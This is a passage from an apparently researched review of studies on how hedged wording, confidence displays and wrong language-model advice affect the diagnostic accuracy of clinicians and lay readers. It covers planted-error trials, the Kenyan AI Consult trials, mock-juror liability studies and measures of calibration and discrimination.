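Impersonal hedges seem to have made people more careful only about the answers that contained them. When an answer in the impersonal group had no hedge, people accepted the AI's mistakes about as often as people who never saw a hedge (67.2% compared with 67.0%). First-person hedges seem to have made people more careful throughout, because they accepted fewer mistakes even in answers without one (56.4%). The participants' comments fit this pattern. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to the AI's limitations, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. A reader who blames the AI rather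 than the question has reason to doubt all its answers, including those without a hedge. But the researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and the estimates are imprecise.

Kim and colleagues warn that hedges could make a model seem more trustworthy than it is, and one participant suspected that they were there to make it "appear thoughtful". People might then be less careful with answers that have no hedge. The table shows no sign of this effect over eight questions, since neither group that saw hedges accepted clearly more unhedged mistakes than people who saw no hedges. A doctor who uses the same model for months could still come to treat an answer without a hedge as safe.

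Hedges appear to have worked by leading people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people said they had based their answer on the AI's in 73.2% of cases without a hedge and 57.4% with one, while their use of internet searches rose from 23.0% to 34.1%. People without the AI were right 74.2% of the time and the AI only 50%, so searching was a good idea in this experiment, and almost anything that made people rely less on the AI would have helped, including a hedge placed at random. Clinicians can check the chart, ask a colleague or order another test, but a warning given regardless of whether the answer is right becomes less useful as the model gets more accurate.

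### Doubt about each step or word

A language model's answer usually contains several claims, and the model's confidence may vary between them. Showing how uncertain each claim is should therefore make the answer easier to check. Villavicencio and colleagues tested this with 192 US adults, most of them graduates and none in medical jobs. Each participant answered eight medical questions with the help of answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. The page also had links and a search panel, and the researchers recorded who used them.

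Four groups, each of 48 people, saw the same answers with uncertainty presented differently. One group saw no uncertainty. Another saw a bar with one figure for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the reasoning with a figure for each step, and a fourth saw words shaded red, with darker shades for greater uncertainty.

| | No uncertainty | Whole answer | Each step | Each word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
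| Accepted right answers | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Accepted wrong answers | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (out of 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |

No display improved accuracy, and none reduced acceptance of wrong answers. Shaded words increased overall agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, a statistically significant rise that was about the same for right and wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level cues reassure readers about parts of an answer. If only a few words are red, a reader may take the rest as confirmed.

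It would be a mistake to trust a word because it is unshaded, since the shading shows how predictable each word was to the model, not whether the claim is true. For the man with chest pain, the model might give "acute" and "probable" similar probabilities, then give "heart attack" a very high one. The doctor would see a harmless adjective in red and the wrong diagnosis in plain black. Some participants found the shading useful for deciding what to check, while others found it distracting.

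People who saw an uncertainty figure for each step checked the answers less often. They clicked a link in 31.8% of responses, compared with 55.7% for people who saw no uncertainty display, and web searches fell from 34.2% to 24.7%. Some of this may have been sensible. People with the step figures searched the web for 33.9% of wrong answers but only 15.7% of right ones, while people without a display showed no significant difference, so the figures may have helped them skip unnecessary checks. But they still accepted just over half of the wrong answers. Villavicencio and colleagues think people used the diagram containing these figures as a substitute for outside checking. A clinician who studied such a diagram could feel that they had verified the diagnosis, even though every figure in it came from the model that made the mistake.

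People who saw a figure for the whole answer or for each step were also less confident in their own answers. A less confident doctor may be more likely to ask a colleague, which could help even if the first diagnosis is no better. The participants had nobody to ask, so the experiment could not detect that benefit.

The results do not show that all displays of this kind are unhelpful. The researchers did not adjust the model's uncertainty figures, and such figures are often too confident when the answer is wrong. They also calculated the figures differently for words than for steps and whole answers, and used a different graphic for each level. Readers may have responded to the bar, diagram or red shading as much as to the level of detail. The questions were also very hard for lay people. One participant who reported checking carefully and being very confident got only half right.

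### What clinicians do with a confidence figure

There seems to be no published randomized trial in which clinicians read the same language model diagnosis with and without a hedge. The closest experiment, by Khanna and colleagues, tested the effect of probabilities on medical students. Studies of practising clinicians mostly concern numbers from image-analysis systems.

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, recruited 28 US clinicians, about 60% radiologists and most of the others oncologists or other professionals in breast cancer care. They classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI was an image classifier, not a language model, and was 81% accurate. The clinicians judged ten images alone, ten with the AI's answer, and ten with its probability for each option. In two further rounds of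 ten, the AI also marked the suspected tumour. The clinicians rated their trust in each suggestion and their agreement with it on a five-point scale, and gave their own diagnosis if they disagreed.

The researchers counted a top probability below 90% as low confidence. When the AI's confidence was low, clinicians rated their trust 0.16 points lower and their agreement 0.19 points lower than for images shown without a probability. They also took about 50% longer to decide. High confidence made no clear difference to trust, agreement or time, although the paper's abstract describes a substantial increase in trust.

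The effect on clinicians' accuracy is unclear because two entries in the published table have probably been swapped. The table gives a fall of 1.5 percentage points with high confidence (p = 0.020, so unlikely to be chance) and a fall of 8.7 points with low confidence (p = 0.675, so easily due to chance). The other results in the table imply that the researchers measured the two effects with similar precision, so the larger fall should have the smaller p-value. Rezaeian and colleagues write that high confidence made clinicians less accurate because they relied on the AI too much. If the swapped entries are the effect sizes, that loss was 8.7 points, which would be serious. If they are the p-values, low confidence reduced accuracy instead.

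The changes in trust and time are clearer, but the stated probabilities may not have caused them. The AI calculated the probabilities from the images, so low probabilities probably appeared beside blurred or ambiguous scans, which clinicians would read slowly and doubtfully anyway. The order of the rounds may also have contributed, because it was the same for all the clinicians and the images without a probability came early. To isolate the effect of the stated probability, researchers would have to show the same image with different probabilities.

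They would also have to keep the rest of the display the same. In the later rounds of this study, clinicians saw a percentage and a marked area together. A radiologist who sees "70%" beside a box drawn around a lump may trust the box, while a doctor who seldom reads ultrasound may rely on the percentage.

Showing uncertainty does not always make doctors slower or more suspicious. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians reviewed areas that an AI had outlined on MRI scans. When they could also see the AI's uncertainty, they rated their trust at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2 and took 38.6 seconds per review instead of 45.2. Trust and speed don't show whether anyone missed an error. The physicians may have gone straight to the uncertain parts and checked them properly, as supporters would hope, or the display may have reassured them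 so that they checked less.

### When doubt leads clinicians to reject good advice

Clinicians can agree with a model less often without judging its advice any better. The classifier in the breast cancer study was right about four times in five, so if clinicians had agreed with it less often whether or not it was right, most of the advice they rejected would have been correct. The study did not report agreement separately for right and wrong suggestions, so its results don't show whether low confidence helped clinicians tell good advice from bad or only made them less willing to agree.

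Critics of hedges can find support in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, even though accuracy rose. Within the group that saw first-person hedges, a hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and of right answers by 3.0. Impersonal hedges reduced them by 15.2 and 11.7 points. Because half the AI's answers were wrong, people gained more than they lost. With a more accurate AI, the balance changes:

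| Share of the AI's answers that are right | Effect of a first-person hedge on accuracy | Effect of an impersonal hedge on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +2.7 points | +1.8 points |
| 65% | +1.0 points | −2.3 points |
| 80% | −0.7 points | −6.3 points |

These projections assume that people would react to each hedge the same way however accurate the AI was, which is unlikely to be exactly true. They also leave out the general caution that first-person hedges seem to have produced. They still show why a hedge that helped with an inaccurate AI could do harm with an accurate one. The last two rows match GPT-4's lowest and highest accuracy in the radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues. Hedges placed mainly on the model's mistakes would do much better than these randomly placed ones.

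Specialists showed a similar trade-off when they doubted an answer because of a weak citation instead of a hedge. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, when dermatology physicians saw no support for an answer, they resisted nearly all the bad advice but also missed most of the good corrections. Their final answers were right in 65.5% of all these decisions, compared with 87.7% when they saw support, partly because the model was wrong more often when they saw none.

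Supporters can reply that a doctor who reads a hedge can put off the decision and order a test. The man with chest pain, for example, could have a scan before he is given blood thinners. These experiments did not offer that choice, because the lay participants had to answer yes or no and the dermatologists had to pick an option. How useful the choice is depends on how often the hedge appears. Most patients with the man's symptoms and ECG are having a heart attack, and a scan delays the treatment that would reopen their arteries. If the model prints "I'm not sure" beside all of them, the doctor will either delay urgent treatment for many patients or learn to ignore the hedge, in which case it won't help the man with the torn aorta.

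## The view that the wrong content does the harm, whatever its wording

Some researchers think a wrong diagnosis misleads clinicians mostly through its content, however the model words it. They disagree with both supporters and critics of rationales, lists and hedges, who assume that wording strongly affects whether clinicians accept a model's mistakes. A doctor who hears that the man with the torn aorta is having a heart attack becomes more likely to believe it, whether the claim comes from a chatbot, a printout or a colleague. On this view, hospitals should worry most about how often a model is wrong and whether clinicians have the time and information to check it.

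Studies of older software give this view some support. ECG software prints a diagnosis in a few words, with no argument for it. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study in which clinicians still accepted a quarter of the software's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation. It also cites research in which erroneous alerts during electronic prescribing led doctors to make more prescribing errors. The radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues saw only a suggested grade, yet they did far worse when it was wrong.

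Khanna and colleagues found that most of the harm came from the wrong advice itself, and far less from adding an explanation to it. This is consistent with the claim that content matters most, but not with the stronger claim that wording makes no difference.

### A trial with planted errors

The main evidence on language models is the trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan that Sánchez describes. Qazi and colleagues published it in *NEJM AI* in 2026 as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional references and recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half could see unmodified recommendations, and the other half could see recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases. The researchers intended these errors to be subtle but clinically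 important, and recognisable to a trained doctor, according to the trial record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

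These averages cover all six cases, including the three without planted errors. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the reasoning score in those cases fell by about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the effect was probably larger still among physicians who read the advice.

Under the plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify* (2025), physicians' reasoning scores combined points for three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a top diagnosis and the next steps. A physician could therefore lose points several times for copying one flawed recommendation, or score well by copying a sound one without much reasoning. The top diagnosis is a more direct measure of whether physicians accepted a wrong diagnosis, but an incorrect top diagnosis did not necessarily match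 the error planted in the recommendation.

The trial also had no group without a model, so it can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of right advice. Suppose physicians average 85% on the three altered cases with right advice and 57% with wrong advice. If they would also average 57% without a model, the wrong advice did no harm, and the whole gap comes from right advice helping the other group. If they would average 80% without a model, wrong advice caused most of the gap. An earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, included a group with only conventional resources, but comparing different physicians across two trials would not settle the question.

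*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* has the same ambiguity. Clinicians in the study diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when software suggested the right answer and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one.

Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with right advice, but did not compare explanations with bare answers or confident sentences with hedged ones. NEJM Clinician describes the danger as a "fluency trap", but no group in the trial saw the same errors in less fluent wording. The trial is strong evidence that wrong content affects even doctors trained to evaluate it, but it does not show how much the wording contributed.

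### Wrong advice from machines and from colleagues

In their reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the result resembles the known effect of inaccurate information, which also occurs when doctors consult one another. If so, calling it automation bias suggests that the problem is specific to machines, which the trial did not test. They add that the right response depends on how accurate the clinician and the AI are, and on how much their errors overlap.

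Overlap matters because a clinician can correct only mistakes that the clinician would not also make. Suppose clinicians alone are right in 70 of 100 cases and a model is right in 80. The same two accuracies allow very different results:

| How errors overlap | Only the clinician is right | Only the model is right | Both are wrong | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians also miss every case the model misses | 0 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
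| Errors are unrelated | 14 | 24 | 6 | 94 |
| Clinicians are right whenever the model is wrong | 20 | 30 | 0 | 100 |

A clinician who always copies the model scores 80 in each row. In the first row, choosing between the clinician's own answer and the model's cannot improve on that score, so resisting the model only loses good corrections. In the last row, copying replaces 20 of the clinician's correct diagnoses with wrong ones. Training clinicians to be more suspicious would help only if they became more suspicious of the model's wrong answers in particular.

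Planted errors that a trained doctor should recognise resemble the last row, but a model's natural errors may not. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians working alone were right in 52% of decisions where the model was wrong and 73% of those where it was right. The physicians and the model tended to struggle with the same questions, so checking the model's answers would help less than a planted-error trial might suggest.

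To show an effect specific to machines, researchers would have to give clinicians the same wrong advice and change only its apparent source. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) did this with chest X-rays. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made physicians' diagnoses worse under either label, even though radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. This supports the view of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, at least as far as the source label is concerned.

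However, a label does not reproduce every difference between a model and a colleague. A doctor may ask a colleague about one difficult patient during a shift, while a model can comment on every patient. The colleague may also know the patient, or visibly hesitate. Even if doctors are equally likely to believe a wrong answer from either source, the model could still mislead them more often.

Testing whether fluent wording itself has an effect requires comparing plain and polished versions of the same wrong diagnosis. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, assured language increases automation bias but found no study that tested this directly. The evidence on longer explanations is mixed. In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a bare answer. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*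 describes research in which persuasive explanations of wrong advice lowered the accuracy of lay readers but not of physicians.

The same team in Pakistan has since shown that information displayed beside a wrong recommendation can affect how well physicians do. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a traffic light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

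This result counts against the claim that only the recommendation matters. But the traffic light didn't only change the tone; it also gave physicians a second opinion on which answers to doubt. Someone who thinks content and the chance to check it matter most could have predicted the benefit. The score also combines sound and flawed recommendations, so some of the gain may have come from physicians accepting more of the sound ones.

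### When outcomes contradict the AI

Clinicians might stop believing a wrong answer once they see how patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

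The labels were false in both experiments. In the first, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the doctors rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how well the drug worked for each group. The correct rating was the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity | Correct rating |
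|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

A short label with no reasons was enough to change both what the doctors did and what they believed afterwards. In the first experiment, the doctors' treatment choices also created evidence that seemed to confirm the label. They treated more of the patients labelled highly sensitive, so about 65% of that group would be expected to recover, compared with 48% of the others. A doctor who remembered only how many patients got better would have concluded that the AI was right.

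That cannot explain the second experiment, where the ratings differed by about 20 points even though both groups recovered equally often. The doctors may have judged the drug mainly by how many treated patients recovered. Their ratings for the highly sensitive group were close to 70 in both experiments, and 70% of treated patients recovered. They had to compare these patients with the untreated ones to see that the drug was useless.

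Vinas and colleagues suggest, more charitably, that the doctors may have followed the AI as they would an established protocol, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. This could justify giving the drug to more patients in one group, but it justifies the final ratings less well, because by then the doctors had seen 60 outcomes.

The experiments do not show that the doctors trusted the label because it came from an AI, since no group saw the same labels from another source. In an earlier study by the same researchers, lay people made similar mistakes with a classification that the researchers had not presented as AI-based. That fits the argument that people follow wrong information from many sources. The task was also about treatment rather than diagnosis, and the doctors had no medical history or examination findings to compare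 with the label.

### How planted errors differ from real ones

The Pakistani trial, like the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, exposed clinicians to far more errors than they would usually see in practice. Physicians in the flawed-advice group could see errors in half their cases. Records from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Kenya, suggest a much lower error rate for a language model in actual use.

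Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the patient's record. Most patients in Penda's network see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. In a later trial with a newer version, experts rated 42 of 1,000 pieces of advice as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

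Such estimates depend on the reviewers. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that Penda's own staff checked 100 outputs from the earlier version and found none unsafe. If 7.8% of outputs were harmful, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one, so the two reviews probably covered different kinds of cases or used different standards.

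A doctor who keeps seeing a language model make mistakes may become suspicious, while one who has seen 50 good answers in a row may stop checking before the next bad one. If so, experiments with frequent errors would understate how readily doctors accept each error in practice. Nobody appears to have tested whether clinicians miss a language model's errors more often when those errors are rare.

The number of errors still matters a lot. If clinicians accept half of a model's mistakes, a model that is wrong in half of all cases leads to 250 wrong acceptances per 1,000 patients, while one that is wrong in 4% of cases leads to 20. Even if clinicians accepted every mistake the more accurate model made, the total would be only 40. A change in wording would need a very large effect to match that reduction, which is a good argument for putting accuracy first. But the remaining errors could be the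 hardest to notice, particularly if they occur in unusual patients such as the man with the torn aorta.

### What clinicians in Kenya did with bad advice

The later Kenyan trial gives a rare view of how clinicians respond to a model's natural errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The tool reviewed what they entered and showed a red alert when it judged an entry incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from red alerts, along with the clinicians' responses. The counts in the paper's diagram, matched to its published totals, give these results:

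| Experts' rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Clinicians rejected bad advice more often than good advice, so they were not simply obeying the tool. But they followed at least part of 25 of the 42 bad recommendations, and they fully followed bad advice about as often as good advice. Some who partly followed bad advice may have used only the sound parts.

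Ignoring good advice was far more common. Clinicians disregarded 206 sound alerts, and the experts thought only 18 of all 232 refusals were justified. Experiments that focus on planted errors can miss how often clinicians reject good advice.

Some of these 42 cases may not involve a wrong diagnosis, because the alerts also covered history-taking, tests and treatment. Clinicians entered their own decisions before they saw an alert, so a system that gives its advice first might produce a different pattern. The alerts also came with written reasons and a suggested action, and no clinicians saw the same alerts without the reasons, so the figures can't separate the effect of wrong content from the effect of its explanation.

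The trial found no clear effect on patients' health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the estimated odds of failure were lower with AI Consult (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Independent reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospital admissions to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harm, which is the kind a missed aortic tear would cause.

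An earlier study of the same tool, AI Consult, had a more favourable result. Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits and had physicians rate a sample of the records. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%). OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

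AI Consult can also mislead without words, because it shows a green tick when it finds no problem. Physicians identified a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the tool's final rating of the diagnosis was green. Some of the treating clinicians never saw the tick, because the tool ran invisibly for the comparison group, and the physicians judging the errors agreed only modestly on what counted as one. A green tick beside a wrong diagnosis could still reassure a clinician as a written answer might, even though it contains no explanation or hedge for the clinician to question.

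*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial in real care. Researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot from those of physicians who did not, and they call this compelling evidence that the physicians did not copy the model's assessments. The result is evidence against wholesale copying, but physicians could have accepted a few wrong assessments among many ordinary consultations with little effect on the notes as a whole.

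### The legal cost of disagreeing

A doctor may accept a model's diagnosis, however it is worded, because rejecting it feels risky. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports on research with mock jurors. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) describes the method of the main study, also from 2025. More than 1,300 lay people read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or a chest abnormality.

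In the brain case, 56% of participants sided against the radiologist when the account did not mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. In the chest case, 78.7% sided against a radiologist who had disagreed with a correct AI. A radiologist who makes an error therefore faces less legal risk if the AI made the same error.

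This incentive is the same whether the AI is right or wrong, because the doctor doesn't know which it is when making the diagnosis. It probably matters most when the doctor is unsure. A doctor who suspects a torn aorta but sees "Acute heart attack" on the screen might imagine having to explain to a jury why they overruled it. But the mock cases tested only missed abnormalities, and a jury might blame a doctor more harshly for giving a dangerous drug on the AI's advice. The studies also measured lay people's judgements, so they do not show that doctors change diagnoses for fear of being sued.

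When the radiologist and the AI both missed the brain bleed, half of participants sided with the patient, but only one-third did when they learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Bettelheim reports that providing error rates also helped radiologists who had disagreed with the AI. A statement of uncertainty in the patient's record might protect a doctor in the same way, but these studies did not test that.

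Reading a scan twice may also make jurors less likely to blame the radiologist. In a 2026 experiment with 282 mock jurors, nearly 75% thought a radiologist who read a brain scan only once, after the AI's alert, had failed in their duty of care. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the AI's result, according to Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, described the pressure on radiologists: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

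Employers can create similar pressure. During the rollout that Korom and colleagues studied, Penda's managers tracked how often each clinician left a red alert unresolved and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. They also coached staff and improved the tool's reliability. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with a red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where clinicians could not see the alerts. The managers had reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so greater compliance probably helped patients overall. But the measure counted every unresolved alert against the clinician, even when the clinician was right and the model was wrong.

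## Whether a model sounds unsure when it is wrong

A clinician under pressure to follow a model needs a good reason to overrule it, and hedged wording in the model's answer could be one. Experiments suggest that readers are less likely to accept a hedged answer, but this protects patients only if the model hedges mainly when it is wrong. Otherwise, hedging also discourages clinicians from accepting good advice.

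### When a hedge raises accuracy

In the invented set of 100 cases, clinicians using display E started with 70 correct diagnoses, switched from a wrong diagnosis to the right one in 15 cases and from the right diagnosis to a wrong one in 7, and finished with 78 correct. Suppose a hedge halves the chance that a clinician switches to the model's answer, and hedges are spread evenly among the cases where clinicians would have switched.

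| | Helpful switches | Harmful switches | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 15 | 7 | 78 |
| Hedge on 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones | 13.5 | 4.9 | 78.6 |
| Hedge on 20% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones | 13.5 | 6.3 | 77.2 |

Each hedge appears on a fifth of the right answers, so it affects 3 of the 15 helpful switches and prevents half of those, or 1.5. The first hedge also prevents 2.1 harmful switches, which more than makes up for the loss. The second prevents only 0.7, so clinicians end up with fewer correct diagnoses, but a study that counted only harmful switches would still show a benefit.

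With display E, a hedge raises accuracy only if it appears more than about 2.1 times as often on wrong answers as on right ones. This threshold is the number of helpful switches clinicians make without the hedge divided by the number of harmful ones (15 ÷ 7). A stronger hedge doesn't change the threshold, because it increases the gains and losses in proportion. With display P, clinicians made 11 helpful switches and only 3 harmful ones, so the threshold is about 3.7. The first hedge appears three times as often on wrong answers as on right ones, so it would lower their accuracy slightly, from 78 to 77.8. The fewer harmful switches clinicians already make for each helpful one, the more concentrated on wrong answers the hedges must be to improve accuracy.

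Even the second hedge would be worthwhile if each harmful switch did more than about 2.1 times as much damage as a missed correction.

### Calibration and discrimination in numbers

Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

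A common measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

Three invented models, each right in 80 of 100 cases, show how far the two measures can diverge:

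| Model | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 cases | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 90% on 50 cases | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0.66 |
| | 70% on 50 cases | 35 | 15 | | |
| C | 95% on 70 cases | 68 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| | 85% on 30 cases | 12 | 18 | | |

Models A and B are perfectly calibrated, but B's confidence figures help a doctor only a little in finding its mistakes, and A's don't help at all. Model C has the worst calibration, but a doctor who rechecked its 30 less confident answers would find 18 of its 20 mistakes. The doctor would have to know that 85% is a warning from this model, but most readers would find it reassuring. A developer who had tested model C could fix this by printing "40%" instead of "85%", but relabelling model A's figures would not help a doctor find its mistakes.

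Real systems show the same trade-off. *Just how sure are you?* compared several ways of obtaining confidence figures from MedGemma, a small Google model for medical text and images. On one set of image questions, a method called SteerConf had a calibration error of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.693. The researchers' own training method had a higher calibration error, 0.184, but also a higher AUROC, 0.926. According to the paper, methods like SteerConf can score well on calibration by keeping most confidence figures close to the model's average accuracy, much as model A does.

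### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way for a developer to get a confidence estimate is to instruct the model to add a percentage, a score or a phrase to its answer. This works with any model, and clinicians can read the result. However, the model generates the estimate as text, and nothing guarantees that it matches how often the model is right.

Another method uses the probabilities that a language model calculates as it writes. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. If a question has four options, researchers can compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) compared these probabilities with stated confidence on questions with the right option removed. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, stated confidence averaged almost 100% and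 the probability of the chosen letter averaged 66%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the two averages were 86% and 88%, so word probabilities are not always lower than stated confidence.

Word probabilities are also harder to use outside multiple-choice tests. A model may split its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which are the same diagnosis. Some companies don't provide the probabilities, and the researchers could not obtain them for GPT-5.

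The third method is to ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If a model diagnoses a heart attack in seven of ten attempts and aortic dissection in three, its agreement is 70%. This takes more computing, and someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. It also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. If the abnormal ECG leads it to diagnose a heart attack in all ten attempts, agreement is 100% even though the man has an aortic dissection.

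### Confidence on medical questions

Tests on medical questions show large differences between models. Tahermazandarani and colleagues gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams and asked for a confidence figure with each answer. They reported how often each model was wrong with a confidence of about 80% or more. Dividing this by the model's total error rate gives the share of its mistakes that it made with high confidence. The table omits Llama 3 because its published results for the test with no correct option contradict each other.

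| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.8% | 78.4% | 70.6% | 49.8% |
| Average stated confidence | 80.9% | 90.9% | 90.1% | 98.7% |
| Share of mistakes with high confidence | 20% | 83% | 84% | 99% |
| Right option removed: chose a wrong one | 80.8% | 61.8% | 63.2% | 76.2% |
| Right option removed: average confidence | 69.1% | 86.3% | 87.1% | 99.8% |

GPT-4o sounded sure in about five of every six mistakes, and GPT-5 in one of every five. This is an improvement, but it doesn't show that GPT-5's confidence would help a doctor find its errors. Its average confidence was 81%, so many of its right answers may also have fallen below 80%. The study did not measure how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

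Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tested what happens when information seems to be missing. They first added warnings to the questions, such as a note that the details might not be enough for a definite diagnosis. GPT-5's confidence fell by only about one point, and the other models' confidence also stayed high. The researchers see this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but they had removed nothing from the questions and accuracy hardly changed, so there was little reason for confidence to fall.

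The second, more informative test replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose one of the remaining wrong options in 80.8% of cases, but its average confidence fell by 12 points. GPT-4o declined to answer more often, yet its average confidence fell by less than 5 points. However, the replacement option was not quite true, because the question still contained all its clinical details. A model that could identify the missing answer might reasonably have picked the closest alternative. A better test of missing information would delete a finding, such as the unequal blood pressures, and check whether confidence falls.

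*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) tested GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, on 45 invented cases in which a patient's memory problems pointed towards Alzheimer's disease, towards depression or equally towards both. Some cases included conflicting signs, while others lacked information such as cognitive test results. The model answered each case under three versions of the instructions. Its confidence fell when information was missing, from 85% to 78% in cases with strong evidence of Alzheimer's disease. It was right in 93.5% of the trials that had a correct answer, and its AUROC was 0.876.

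Nazzal's study is the best evidence here that a language model's stated confidence can distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones, but it depends on only seven errors. Five of them came from cases with moderate evidence of Alzheimer's disease and some conflicting signs. The model was right in 44% of those trials, with an average confidence of 73%. In cases with moderate evidence of depression and missing information, its average confidence was 71%, but it was right every time. A doctor who saw a figure in the low seventies could not have known which of these two kinds of case it came from. Nazzal also compared other GPT models and found that the confidence of newer or stronger ones did not necessarily separate right diagnoses from wrong ones any better.

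### Confidence on medical images

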